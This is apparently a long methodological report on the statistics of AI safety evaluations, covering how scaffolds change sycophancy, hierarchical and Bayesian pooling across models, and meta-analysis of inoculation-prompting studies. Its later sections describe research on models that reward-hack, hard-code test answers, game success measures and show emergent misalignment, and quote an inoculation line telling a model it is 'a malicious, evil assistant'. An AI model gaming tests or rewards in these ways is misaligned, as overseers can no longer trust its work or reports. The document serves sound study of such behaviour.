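| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All answers pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Judged only by the pooled result, map-reduce appears to have made no difference. It narrowly failed the equivalence test, as its 90% interval, calculated from questions answered in both set-ups, ran from −1.5 to +2.1 and missed the margin by less than a tenth of a point. ReAct passed the same test, although DeepSeek gained 6.8 points with it. Collecting more answers from the same models would make this problem worse, because the interval around an average near zero would narrow and pass more easily.

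The interaction test on sycophancy gave a statistic of 184, compared with an average of 12 expected by chance. A prediction interval calculated from the five changes would run from about −39 to +40 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The starting rates explain part of the pattern. Llama began at 11%, so it could not have fallen by 16.8 points, while Opus had more room to fall. Under map-reduce, all five models ended up between 30% and 46%. When the models divided each task into smaller questions, Opus repeated the user's political views, values or opinions in about half of its questions, and Llama in about a quarter. When Opus did so, it resisted the user's opinion 19% of the time, compared with 46% otherwise. This analysis was not planned in advance, and it can't show that repeating the user's views caused the change.

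The critic had more consistent effects on sycophancy. Four of the five models improved, by 1.2 to 4.6 points, and Mistral lost 0.4. The critic's instructions mentioned sycophancy, which may have helped. The author still recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold before using it to reduce sycophancy.

### Effects of answer format and scoring

Some of the differences may come from how the study measured safety. Three of the four tests used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options to the separate calls that handled the smaller questions. When the author repeated 200 questions on five models with the options restored, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety, but Llama recovered none. On those four models, much of the measured loss therefore came from the missing options, not from a greater tendency to give unsafe answers.

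Format also affected comparisons between models. In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without answer options, both directly and through a version of map-reduce that kept each question whole. On the sycophancy questions, the safe rate averaged over both set-ups was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points with options but trailed it by 15 points without them. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model scored the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

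The choice of scoring method can reverse a finding. The author compared the AI scorer with a common alternative that looks for keywords typical of refusals. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, it showed DeepSeek falling 14.2 points, while the AI scorer showed a rise of 3.6. The treatment of answers that the scoring program could not read also affected results. On the multiple-choice tests, Gemini's change with ReAct was −1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and +0.6 if the author left them out. This choice mattered less for the critic, shifting no model's change by more than about 0.6 points.

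The October revision shows how much such details matter. In the February post, 83.0% of multiple-choice answers on BBQ were safe, 16.2 points below the rate for open answers. In the revision, 94.3% were safe and the gap was 4.8 points. The post also reported that all three scaffolds improved average resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. After the mislabelled Gemini answers were removed, only the critic had a gain of that size.

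An error that affects one model more than others increases the between-model spread, τ, while an error that affects all models equally cancels out. A wide prediction interval can therefore reflect differences in how well the scoring works on each model, as well as differences in how the models respond. Anyone planning to use the same tests on a seventh model should expect both kinds of variation, but finding out how the critic affects users would require separating them, which can't be done with the six published changes.

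### Whether six chosen models can represent others

The main objection to the wider intervals is that the author picked the six models for variety, one from each of six companies, rather than at random. There is no list of all AI models to draw from, and future models do not exist yet. On this view, the interval from −3.2 to +1.6 describes a population that the author never sampled.

Rice, Higgins and Lumley make a related point in defense of the fixed treatment. In *A re-appraisal of fixed effect(s) meta-analysis*, they argue that an average over the cases at hand answers a sensible question however much the effects differ. They recommend judging an analysis by the question it answers, not by whether its model is literally true. The study's pooled interval is a good answer to the question of how the critic changed average safety on these six models.

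But the same numbers can mean different things depending on what a meta-analysis estimates. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* gives an example of two meta-analyses that both find an average effect of −0.33, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.18. One assumes a single true effect, so the interval shows where that effect is likely to lie. The other allows the effect to vary, so the interval shows only where the average is likely to lie, and individual effects may be well outside it.

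Random-effects models can be used without a random sample as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a larger effect in one case than in another. Higgins and colleagues limit their predictions to new cases that are "sufficiently similar" to those already studied. It would have been hard to guess in advance that the critic would help Llama and harm Mistral, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a seventh large chat model from early 2026. It is much less reasonable for a small model or one built for reasoning, since the study tested neither. For a direct successor to GPT-5.2, the loss of 3.9 points on GPT-5.2 is probably a better guide than the average.

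The choice of models could bias the estimated spread, τ, in either direction. The six models come from different companies, so they may vary more than a typical set, which would make τ too large. But they are all large, recent chat models, and if that makes them less varied than the models people use, τ would be too small. With six models, there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact limits of the prediction interval, but it doesn't justify applying the narrow interval to other models. Doing so would assume that the critic has the same average effect on untested models as on the tested ones. That assumption is stronger than exchangeability, and the study has no evidence for it. Anyone who rejects the wider interval because the models were not a sample should limit the claim of equivalence to the six models.

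Even then, the average may not be what people need. *Taking meta-analysis heterogeneity seriously* (2014) criticises treating cases as draws from a distribution and then reporting only its mean. The scaffold study's author had a similar reservation about the critic, writing in the February post that "the aggregate equivalence here is misleading". A company that runs GPT-5.2 has a direct estimate of a 3.9-point loss on these tests, and the gain on Llama does not offset that loss for the company's users.

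## Hierarchical models at the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

A company that wants to add a critic to GPT-5.2 can look at GPT-5.2's own result, which is noisy, or at the average over six AI models, which may not apply to GPT-5.2. A hierarchical model combines the two by estimating the average and each AI model's effect together. It pulls each result toward the average, more so when the result is noisy and less so when the AI models seem to differ a lot. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST have both promoted this kind of analysis for AI tests.

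### What the institutes tried

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and free software from the UK AI Security Institute. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before the test. It then uses the data to update the prior into a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical analysis put overall performance midway between the two scores. A plain average would too, but the researchers doubt that its standard error would be reliable.

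Luettgau and colleagues then compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Both ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical analysis showed GPT-4o ahead on two of them. The researchers point out that the hierarchical intervals were wider than the conventional error bars, which they consider overconfident. But the hierarchical intervals cover 95%, while the conventional bars extend only one standard error on each side, so the hierarchical intervals would be about twice as wide even if both methods estimated the same uncertainty. On one coding benchmark with 1,000 questions, the hierarchical interval for Claude ran from 34% to 40%. An ordinary 95% interval for a score of 37% is the same, so pooling made almost no difference with that much data.

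The third demonstration comes closest to testing an intervention. The researchers gave four AI models up to 165 multi-step tasks, with ten attempts at each, and asked whether more reasoning effort helped. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. They varied the effort on only these two AI models, so the data provide very little evidence of how the effect differs across AI models.

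In a NIST report, Keller and colleagues applied a similar method, a generalized linear mixed model, to 22 AI models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual knowledge. They distinguished accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. An interval for the second has to allow for the choice of questions as well as for randomness in the answers.

NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the methods on the science benchmark. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. They are valid for accuracy on similar questions, but repeated attempts can narrow them, and the mixed model narrows them further. All the methods give similar accuracy estimates, so the gain is in precision, and it depends on extra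 assumptions about the data. Two AI models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions.

Evaluators can also use the mixed model to decide which data to collect next. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical validity. On the table task, the AI models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others, so new questions would help more there. On the logic task, answers to the same question varied more, so repeated attempts would help more there than on the table task.

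### A hierarchical model of a safety intervention

Both institutes mainly studied accuracy, but the same approach can describe a safety intervention. One version is

log-odds of an unsafe answer = a + q − x × (β + u + v + r)

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| a | how unsafe this AI model was before the intervention |
| q | how easily this request draws an unsafe answer from any AI model |
| x | 1 with the intervention, 0 without it |
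| β | the average effect of the intervention |
| u | how far the effect on this AI model departs from the average |
| v | how far the effect on this request departs from the average |
| r | how far the effect in this training run (seed) departs from the average for its AI model |

The deviations u, v and r follow bell curves centred on zero, and the standard deviation of u is τ, the between-model spread. The formula has no separate term for randomness in a single answer because it gives only the probability that the answer is unsafe.

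Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, let one average effect apply to AI models with very different starting rates. If β is 0.7, the intervention halves the odds of an unsafe answer. That lowers an unsafe rate of 20% to about 11%, and a rate of 4% to about 2%.

Leaving a term out of the analysis shifts its variation to other terms or makes the results look too precise. Without v, for example, the analysis doesn't account for every AI model receiving the same requests. With one training run per AI model, it can't separate u from r. If the true effects have a spread of 3 points between AI models and 4 points between seeds, the analysis will find a single spread of about 5 points and may attribute all of it to the AI models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same problem in tests scored by AI judges. One run of each combination isn't enough to measure the noise, so that study used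 three.

### How partial pooling works

Suppose the intervention lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points on average, but one AI model's own result is 1 point worse, with a standard error s of 3 points. The analysis has two pieces of information about that AI model. Its own result is −1, with variance s². The other AI models suggest an effect near 6, with variance τ². Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives

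estimate = (own/s² + average/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² turns this into

estimate = w × own + (1 − w) × average, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

If τ is zero, w is zero and every AI model's estimate is the average. If τ is very large, w is close to 1 and each estimate is close to that AI model's own result, as it would be if the models were reported separately.

| Spread τ | Weight w | Reported effect (points) | 95% interval | Chance that the intervention does harm |
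|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | +3.8 | +0.6 to +7.1 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.80 | +0.4 | −4.9 to +5.7 | 44% |

The last two columns are calculated as if the average and τ were known exactly. The same test result can support a confident claim of benefit or no claim at all, depending on how much AI models usually differ.

If τ is 2, the larger figure is right and pooling has removed noise. An AI model's unusually bad result is probably partly due to chance. Among AI models whose own result was −1, the average true benefit would be 3.8 points, and the intervention would make only about 1 in 100 worse. Rejecting it for all of them would deny nearly all their users a real improvement.

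But the calculation assumes that the intervention's effect on this AI model comes from the same bell curve as its effects on the others. Suppose the model's developer trained it differently, and the intervention makes it 4 points worse. With τ set at 2, the analysis would estimate a benefit of 2.9 points on average. In about 36% of studies, the whole 95% interval would lie above zero, so pooling would make the harm look like a statistically clear benefit.

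Drug researchers face the same trade-off in basket trials, which test one treatment on several groups of patients. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) explain in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that borrowing information between groups can improve power and precision, but can also bias the estimates and raise error rates.

More data on the doubtful AI model would help settle the matter. Nine times as many independent observations would reduce s to 1 point. If the result stayed at −1, the estimate would then be only +0.4, even with τ at 2. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) showed this effect of sample size in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, using data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites. When they cut one site from 138 children to 30, the analysis pulled its estimate much more strongly toward the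 average, and when they enlarged it to 300, the pull weakened.

### Whether pooling replaces corrections for multiple tests

Luettgau and colleagues write that their method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the effects at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary for general readers likewise says the method can compare many AI models without statistical adjustments. None of the three demonstrations measured how often the method leads to false claims.

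Any protection a hierarchical model gives against false claims comes from partial pooling, as Gelman and colleagues explain, not from estimating everything at once. An ordinary regression with a separate effect for each AI model also estimates everything at once, and its tests still need the usual corrections. Corrections such as Bonferroni leave the estimates unchanged and require stronger evidence. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so differences between them have to be larger to stand out. With s = 3 and τ = 2, it multiplies the test statistic for a difference between two AI models by 0.55.

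Their best-known example concerns coaching for a school test. They simulated eight schools whose true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, which is small compared with the standard errors of 9 to 18 points, and compared every pair of schools. Separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences pointed the right way. Partial pooling, like a correction for multiple comparisons, produced fewer significant differences. They appeared in 5% of simulations, and 89% of them pointed the right way.

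Gelman and colleagues also object to the goal of the usual corrections, much as Rothman did. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about claiming an effect where none exists than about getting an effect's direction wrong or greatly misjudging its size.

This argument works well for the claim that an intervention helps one AI model more than another, but less well for the claim that it helps a particular model at all. Partial pooling draws estimates toward their common average, so when the average effect is large, pooling can lead to more claims of benefit rather than fewer. In the coaching data, students at one school scored 1 point worse after coaching, with a standard error of 9, but the pooled analysis reported a gain of 5. In the programme for premature babies, with each site split by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while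 none of the pooled intervals came close to zero.

Pooling makes claims of benefit more cautious when the average effect is near zero. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman simulated a million effects centred on zero, with a spread half as large as the standard error. The 95% intervals calculated separately for each effect excluded zero in 7.4% of cases, and 14% of those had the wrong sign. The Bayesian intervals excluded zero in only 62 of the million cases. But this analysis used the true distribution of effects as its prior, and Gelman states that the result assumes the prior and the description of the data are correct. When the spread is unknown, Gelman suggests estimating it from many comparisons, which a study of six AI models doesn't have.

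The AI models must also be exchangeable, as for a prediction interval. Gelman and colleagues say the analysis should include any reason to expect a larger effect on some of them. If an intervention is likely to work less well on small AI models, the analysis can include size and draw each result toward the value expected for an AI model of that size. But the relationship between size and effect is hard to estimate from only six AI models.

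Pooling, like a correction, also cannot account for results that researchers never enter. Gelman admitted in a 2014 post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, to spending "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons" despite the 2012 article. The post cites his later work with Eric Loken on how multiple comparisons can cause trouble even when researchers chose their hypothesis in advance and did not search for significant results.

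### Why six models leave the prior to decide

In another invented study, the effects on six AI models are +11, +9, +8, +6, +3 and −1 points, each with a standard error of 3. The average is 6 and the variance is 19.2. Noise accounts for 9 of that variance, which leaves 10.2 for real differences between the models and gives an estimated τ of 3.2. But the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 10. The data fit τ = 2 only 1.6 times as well as τ = 6, yet the estimated effect on the model that scored −1 is +3.8 if τ = 2 and +0.4 if τ = 6.

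A Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of τ. With so little data, the prior strongly influences the result. A common choice is a half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 1 point, it gives a 95% probability that τ is below 2 points. The table shows results from the same six effects under three priors.

| Prior on τ | Reported effect on the weakest AI model | Chance that it is harmed | Chance that a seventh is harmed | AI models with a clear benefit |
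|---|---|---|---|---|
| half-normal, scale 1 point | +5.2 | under 1% | under 1% | 6 of 6 |
| half-normal, scale 5 points | +2.7 | 18% | 7% | 4 of 6 |
| all values equally likely | +2.0 | 26% | 11% | 4 of 6 |

The average stays at 6 under all three priors. Separate tests at the 5% level would indicate a benefit on four of the six AI models, or three after Holm's correction. A hierarchical analysis with the tightest prior would indicate a benefit on all six, including the one whose own result was negative.

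That prior resembles some in *HiBayES*, which used half-normal priors with scales from 0.1 to 1 for the various spreads, measured in log-odds. At an unsafe rate of about 11%, a scale of 0.1 corresponds to about 1 point and a scale of 0.5 to about 5. Luettgau and colleagues chose these priors for accuracy scores, not for the effects of interventions, and had enough data to outweigh them. The scores of 47% and 84% in their first demonstration differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, far more than expected under a prior with a scale of 0.1, but they had thousands of answers. Six effects with standard errors of 3 points would not be enough to outweigh such a prior.

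*The Quantification of Replicability*, a 2026 study of genetic data, notes that without a prior, estimates of τ, the spread, often collapse to zero when there are few studies, and that a suitable prior prevents this. If the true τ were 2 in the invented study, the simple estimate would be zero about 37% of the time. Every AI model, including any that the intervention harmed, would then be assigned the average effect. The most likely value of τ in the coaching data was also zero, although the schools' results ranged from −3 to +28.

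Researchers can sometimes base the prior on earlier data. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) built its prior from many similar pairs of genetic variants and proteins, because no single pair had enough studies. A laboratory could do the same with the spreads it found for earlier interventions. Without such a record, it needs a general-purpose prior, and the advice on these has changed. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), Gelman suggested treating all values of the standard deviation as equally likely, or using a half-t prior when there are few groups. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. A scale of 1 in log-odds would be about 10 points here, ten times as wide as the tightest priors in *HiBayES*.

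The prior in a hierarchical analysis can determine its conclusion. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two invented AI models, A and B. They scored the same on two large tasks, but on a small third task A got 100 of 200 questions right and B got 115. Resampling the answers gave an interval for A's average score minus B's of −5.9 to +1.0 points, so the data did not settle which was better. A hierarchical analysis gave −2.1 to −0.3, which favours B. B really was better in this example, but the priors already assumed this. They had as much weight as about 4,000 imaginary answers for each AI model, with A right 50% of the time and B 52.5%.

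### Checks to report

The most useful check is to repeat the analysis with at least one tight and one loose prior on τ, and to report each AI model's effect under both. Reporting only the average would hide how much the results depend on the prior. In *Fluoride Varnish in a Changing Preventive Environment* (2025), a reanalysis of dental trials, the estimated share of tooth decay prevented ranged only from 0.380 to 0.389 across four priors, but the estimated spread and the extremes of the predictions changed more.

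Researchers should report each AI model's own result beside its pooled estimate, so that readers can see when pooling has turned a measured loss into an estimated gain. They can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one AI model at a time. In the invented study, leaving out the model with the weakest result lowers the estimated τ from 3.2 to 0.5, so nearly all the evidence that AI models differ comes from that one result. The result is also about 2.5 standard errors below the value predicted from the other five, which is a good reason to test that model again before pooling it with them.

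A bell curve assigns little probability to an AI model responding very differently from the others, so researchers can also try a distribution with heavier tails, which pulls outlying results less strongly toward the average. Finally, they can simulate studies in which the intervention harms one AI model and count how often the analysis finds a benefit for that model. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* recommends using simulations to set the standard of evidence for each group of patients.

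### Which extra data reduce which uncertainty

More data help only if they address the source of the uncertainty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with results from 22 benchmarks for AI agents. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks AI models when each can run in different scaffolds. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = V / (V + T/n + A/k + E/(n × k))

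V is the variance from lasting differences between AI models. T measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, and A measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has n tasks and k scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the terms containing n disappear, but A/k remains.

On the nine benchmarks analysed individually, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On one web-browsing test, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks was projected to raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and A is as hard to estimate from three scaffolds as τ is from a few AI models.

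Hardy and colleagues also provide some evidence that hierarchical estimates predict new results better than simple average scores do. Rankings based on the hierarchical estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 with rankings on four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for rankings based on average scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 AI models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

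The same reasoning applies to an intervention. Suppose researchers test six AI models, with three seeds each, on 200 requests. The effect has a standard deviation of 4 points between AI models, 4 between seeds and 20 between requests. The noise in a single pair of answers, one with the intervention and one without, is 46 points. The table shows the standard errors, in points, before any pooling.

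| Change to the study | Average over AI models in general | Effect on one tested AI model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Twice as many answers per request | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Twice as many requests | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Twice as many seeds | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Twice as many AI models | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Doubling either the seeds or the AI models raises the number of training runs from 18 to 36. Extra seeds help most with a claim about one AI model. Adding AI models helps most with a claim about AI models in general, and would also improve the estimate of τ and therefore the choice of how strongly to pool.

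If the claim covers only the six tested AI models, the standard error of the average falls from 2.5 to 1.9 without any new data. In a similar example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three AI models rated answers by language learners. The reliability of the ratings rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the analysis treated the three models as a fixed panel instead of a sample. The higher figure is valid only for a claim about how those three models judge the answers.

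## Inoculation prompting in separate studies: what a meta-analysis could combine

Evidence on a safety intervention often comes from several teams that used different models, tests and numbers of training runs. Several groups studied a training method called inoculation prompting between October 2025 and November 2026. Their papers show what researchers have to publish before anyone can combine their results in a meta-analysis.

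### Asking for the behaviour during training

Training examples can teach a model a useful skill and a bad habit at the same time. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad habit in the training instructions, then leave that request out when people use the model. Two teams independently described the method in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the models cheated less under ordinary instructions and solved more problems correctly.

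Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used inoculation prompting against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also behaves badly on unrelated topics. Schreiber and Goldstein studied the same problem. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data, and the misalignment almost disappeared when the trained model was tested without that line.

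The usual explanation is that training changes a model less when its answers already match the examples. Wichers and colleagues express this as a rough formula:

change in the habit ≈ k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

Here k measures how much of what a model learns with the instruction carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose k is 1, the training examples always show the habit, and the model never showed it before training. Ordinary training would raise the habit's rate by 100 percentage points. With an instruction that already produces the habit 80% of the time, training would raise it by only 20. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1. The method can also block useful traits. When the researchers inoculated against playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be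 empathetic.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on its own models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The misalignment came from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

### Results from separate teams

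Later studies found that the benefit depends on the test prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Inoculation reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 11% to 6%, but the share rose to 13% when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back at test time. With the instruction back, the inoculated models also identified themselves as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation and tested without the instruction.

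Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, developed a stratified version that repeats a small set of clean examples (those without the bad habit) under varied ordinary instructions and inoculates the rest. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They also tested the earlier versions for comparison, and the last row of the table gives their results for plain inoculation.

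| Study | Models | Training runs per condition | Unwanted behaviour | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B | 3 | misaligned answers to eight questions | charts only |
| Wichers and colleagues | Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5, Mixtral, Llama 3, Gemma | 5 or more, but 1 for Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 | cheating on code, reliance on a false pattern, sycophancy, harassment | charts only |
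| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 10, one of them excluded | misaligned answers to eight questions | +5 points |
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | five models in six model–trait pairs | 3 | a different trait in each pair | averages of rescaled scores |
| Africa and Holmes | Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 | 3 | dangerous sports advice, scored from 0 to 100 | +60, +58 and 0 points |

### Choosing an effect measure and finding the standard errors

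A meta-analysis starts by expressing every result on the same scale. Percentage points would suit most of these studies, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is a proportional reduction. A reduction of 75–90% is about 8 to 9 points if the starting rate was 10%, and 60 to 72 points if it was 80%. The danger scores are also a problem because they are not rates. An average of 30 could mean that three answers in ten are extremely dangerous or that all are somewhat dangerous.

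Dymkiewicz and colleagues rescaled each trait so that 0 is the model before training and 1 is the model after ordinary training. They then set any score above 1 to 1, so an intervention that made a model worse than ordinary training did would count as having no effect. In Africa and Holmes's tests, stratified inoculation did make OLMo worse on harassment, with a score of 20.3 compared with 8.8 after ordinary training.

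Next, each effect needs a standard error that includes variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues report 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own results. If each sample consists of three run averages, 1 in 27 samples (3.7%) will contain only the lowest average, and another 1 in 27 only the highest. A 95% interval leaves out just 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest run to the highest. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so such an interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

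An analyst can't yet combine these studies into one average. From Tan and colleagues, the analyst would need the rate for each training run behind the charts. From Wichers and colleagues, they would need the same rates for every instruction tried. To include the 75–90% reduction, they would need its starting rates and a standard error. To include Dubiński and colleagues' result, they would need the rates for each run with and without inoculation, including the excluded run. Dymkiewicz and colleagues list their scores before rescaling in an appendix, but each pair combines a different trait with a model, so a difference between two pairs could come from the trait or the model.

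### Weighting the results and measuring their spread

Africa and Holmes's three results for plain inoculation are comparable because all three models had the same training and test. On the 0-to-100 scale, the danger score fell from 88.7 to 28.5 for Qwen, from 76.9 to 19.4 for Gemma and from 42.5 to 42.4 for OLMo. Each score is an average over three runs and has no standard error. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, as the five Llama runs by Fraser and colleagues suggest, each change in score has a standard error of about 3.3 points.

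A meta-analysis weights each result by

w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is its standard error and τ is the between-model spread. If τ is zero, ten times as many training runs give a result ten times the weight. Here τ is about 34 points, so they would add less than 1% to the weight. The three models count almost equally, and the average effect is 39 points.

Analysts often describe how much results vary with a figure called I². It starts from Q, the sum of the squared distances between each result and the average, with each distance measured in standard errors and the average weighted as if τ were zero. If all n true effects were equal, Q would average n − 1. The formula is

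I² = (Q − (n − 1)) / Q

with negative values set to zero. Here Q is about 216, so I² is 99%. This means that an estimated 99% of the variation between the three results reflects real differences and 1% reflects noise.

I² is a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. For the critic that checked answers on six models, τ was about 2.7 points and I² was a little over 80%. Using ten times as many test questions would raise I² to about 98% without changing how the models respond. That is nearly as high as the I² for inoculation, although the critic's spread is less than a tenth as large. A low I² can also come from small, noisy studies. To estimate how much another model might differ, readers need τ or a prediction interval.

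The effect depends on the behaviour as well as the model. Africa and Holmes also tried stratified inoculation on four other tasks. The table shows its effect on each, in points on a 0–100 scale, compared with ordinary training.

| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a measure of success | +61.5 | +63.0 | +12.9 |
| Hard-coding test answers | +91.4 | +93.2 | +81.4 |
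| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +12.1 | not tested | +0.2 |
| Harassment | +6.5 | +3.3 | −11.5 |

Averaging all 11 results gives about 38 points, which is a poor estimate for each of the four tasks. A better analysis would estimate each behaviour separately, or include a variable that might explain the differences, such as how strongly the instruction produces the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found that this correlated with how well an instruction worked as inoculation in four settings, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth setting, several instructions worked even though none made Qwen 2 cheat before training.

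OLMo's results partly fit this explanation. When Africa and Holmes gave the untrained models the instruction from the first task, Qwen and Gemma gave misaligned answers to general questions about 12% of the time, and OLMo never did. Three models are too few to test the idea, and those questions did not measure gaming directly.

### The Hartung–Knapp correction

A standard random-effects meta-analysis sets its 95% interval at 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated mean, which is too narrow when there are few models, as the map-reduce results showed. If models differ by much more than the noise, the interval contains the true mean only about 70% of the time with two models, 81% with three and 89% with six.

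Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed a correction that estimates the standard error of the average from how far the results actually lie from it:

SE² = Σ w(y − μ̂)² / ((n − 1) × Σ w)

Here y is each result, μ̂ is the weighted average and Σ means the sum over all results. The correction also replaces the multiplier 1.96 with one from the t-distribution, 4.30 for three results.

| Analysis of the danger scores | 95% interval for the average effect |
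|---|---|
| These three models only | +36 to +43 |
| Models in general, standard method | +1 to +78 |
| Models in general, Hartung–Knapp | −45 to +124 |

With equal weights, both methods for models in general give a standard error of 19.6 points, so their results differ only because of the multiplier. The standard method gives a p-value of 0.045, which many papers would report as evidence that inoculation works on average. The corrected p-value is 0.18. An effect of 124 points is impossible on this scale, which suggests that the bell-curve assumption fits badly and that three models provide little information about the average over others. Six models with the same mean and spread would give an interval of about +4 to +75.

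If a few results agree closely by luck, the correction can produce a smaller standard error than the usual one, and the interval can become narrower. Some analysts therefore use whichever standard error is larger. Corrections of this kind don't make up for missing results or for models that resemble one another.

### Selective publication

Analysts who combine studies in a meta-analysis assume that the available results are a fair selection of those that researchers obtained. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of 5 points, each study has a standard error of 5, and only statistically significant improvements are published. About 17% of the studies would be published, and their average effect would be 12.5 points. Adding more studies selected this way would make this inflated estimate look more precise. Analysts can check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, a common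 sign of selective publication, but they usually want at least ten studies for this.

Selection also happens inside papers. Riché and colleagues compared inoculation with their own method, and in four of their nine setups they kept the best of three inoculation instructions. That favored inoculation in the comparison, but it makes the results less useful for estimating how well inoculation usually works. If the three instructions were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 4 points, picking the largest estimate would overstate the effect by 3.4 points on average. Wichers and colleagues handled this better by showing their best and worst instructions in the main charts and the others in an appendix. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

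Dubiński and colleagues trained ten inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 and excluded the one on which inoculation had failed. They disclosed the exclusion, and it suited their purpose of testing whether the successful copies were hiding misalignment. A meta-analysis of the method's effect would have to include the failed copy. The failure also matters in itself, because one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

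Developers can bias the evidence further by reporting only the models on which a method worked. Suppose inoculation works on half of all models. A company tries it on ten, keeps it for the five it helped, and publishes only those five results. A meta-analysis would find five successes out of five, but inoculation would still have only an even chance of working on the next company's model. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that Anthropic thought the method worthwhile, but it doesn't provide two more estimates of the effect. To estimate the effect, Anthropic would have to train comparable copies without inoculation.

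Some selection of models is hard to avoid. Africa and Holmes left Gemma out of the test on users' wrong answers because ordinary training had not made it sycophantic, so inoculation had nothing to prevent. The remaining results apply only to models that become sycophantic under ordinary training, and a developer doesn't know in advance whether a new model will.

### When models are related

The intervals for models in general also assume that each model provides independent evidence. Models built from the same base model usually share most of what they learned before their final training, so they may respond similarly to inoculation. Models from different companies can also be related if they learned from the same data or from answers written by the same teacher model.

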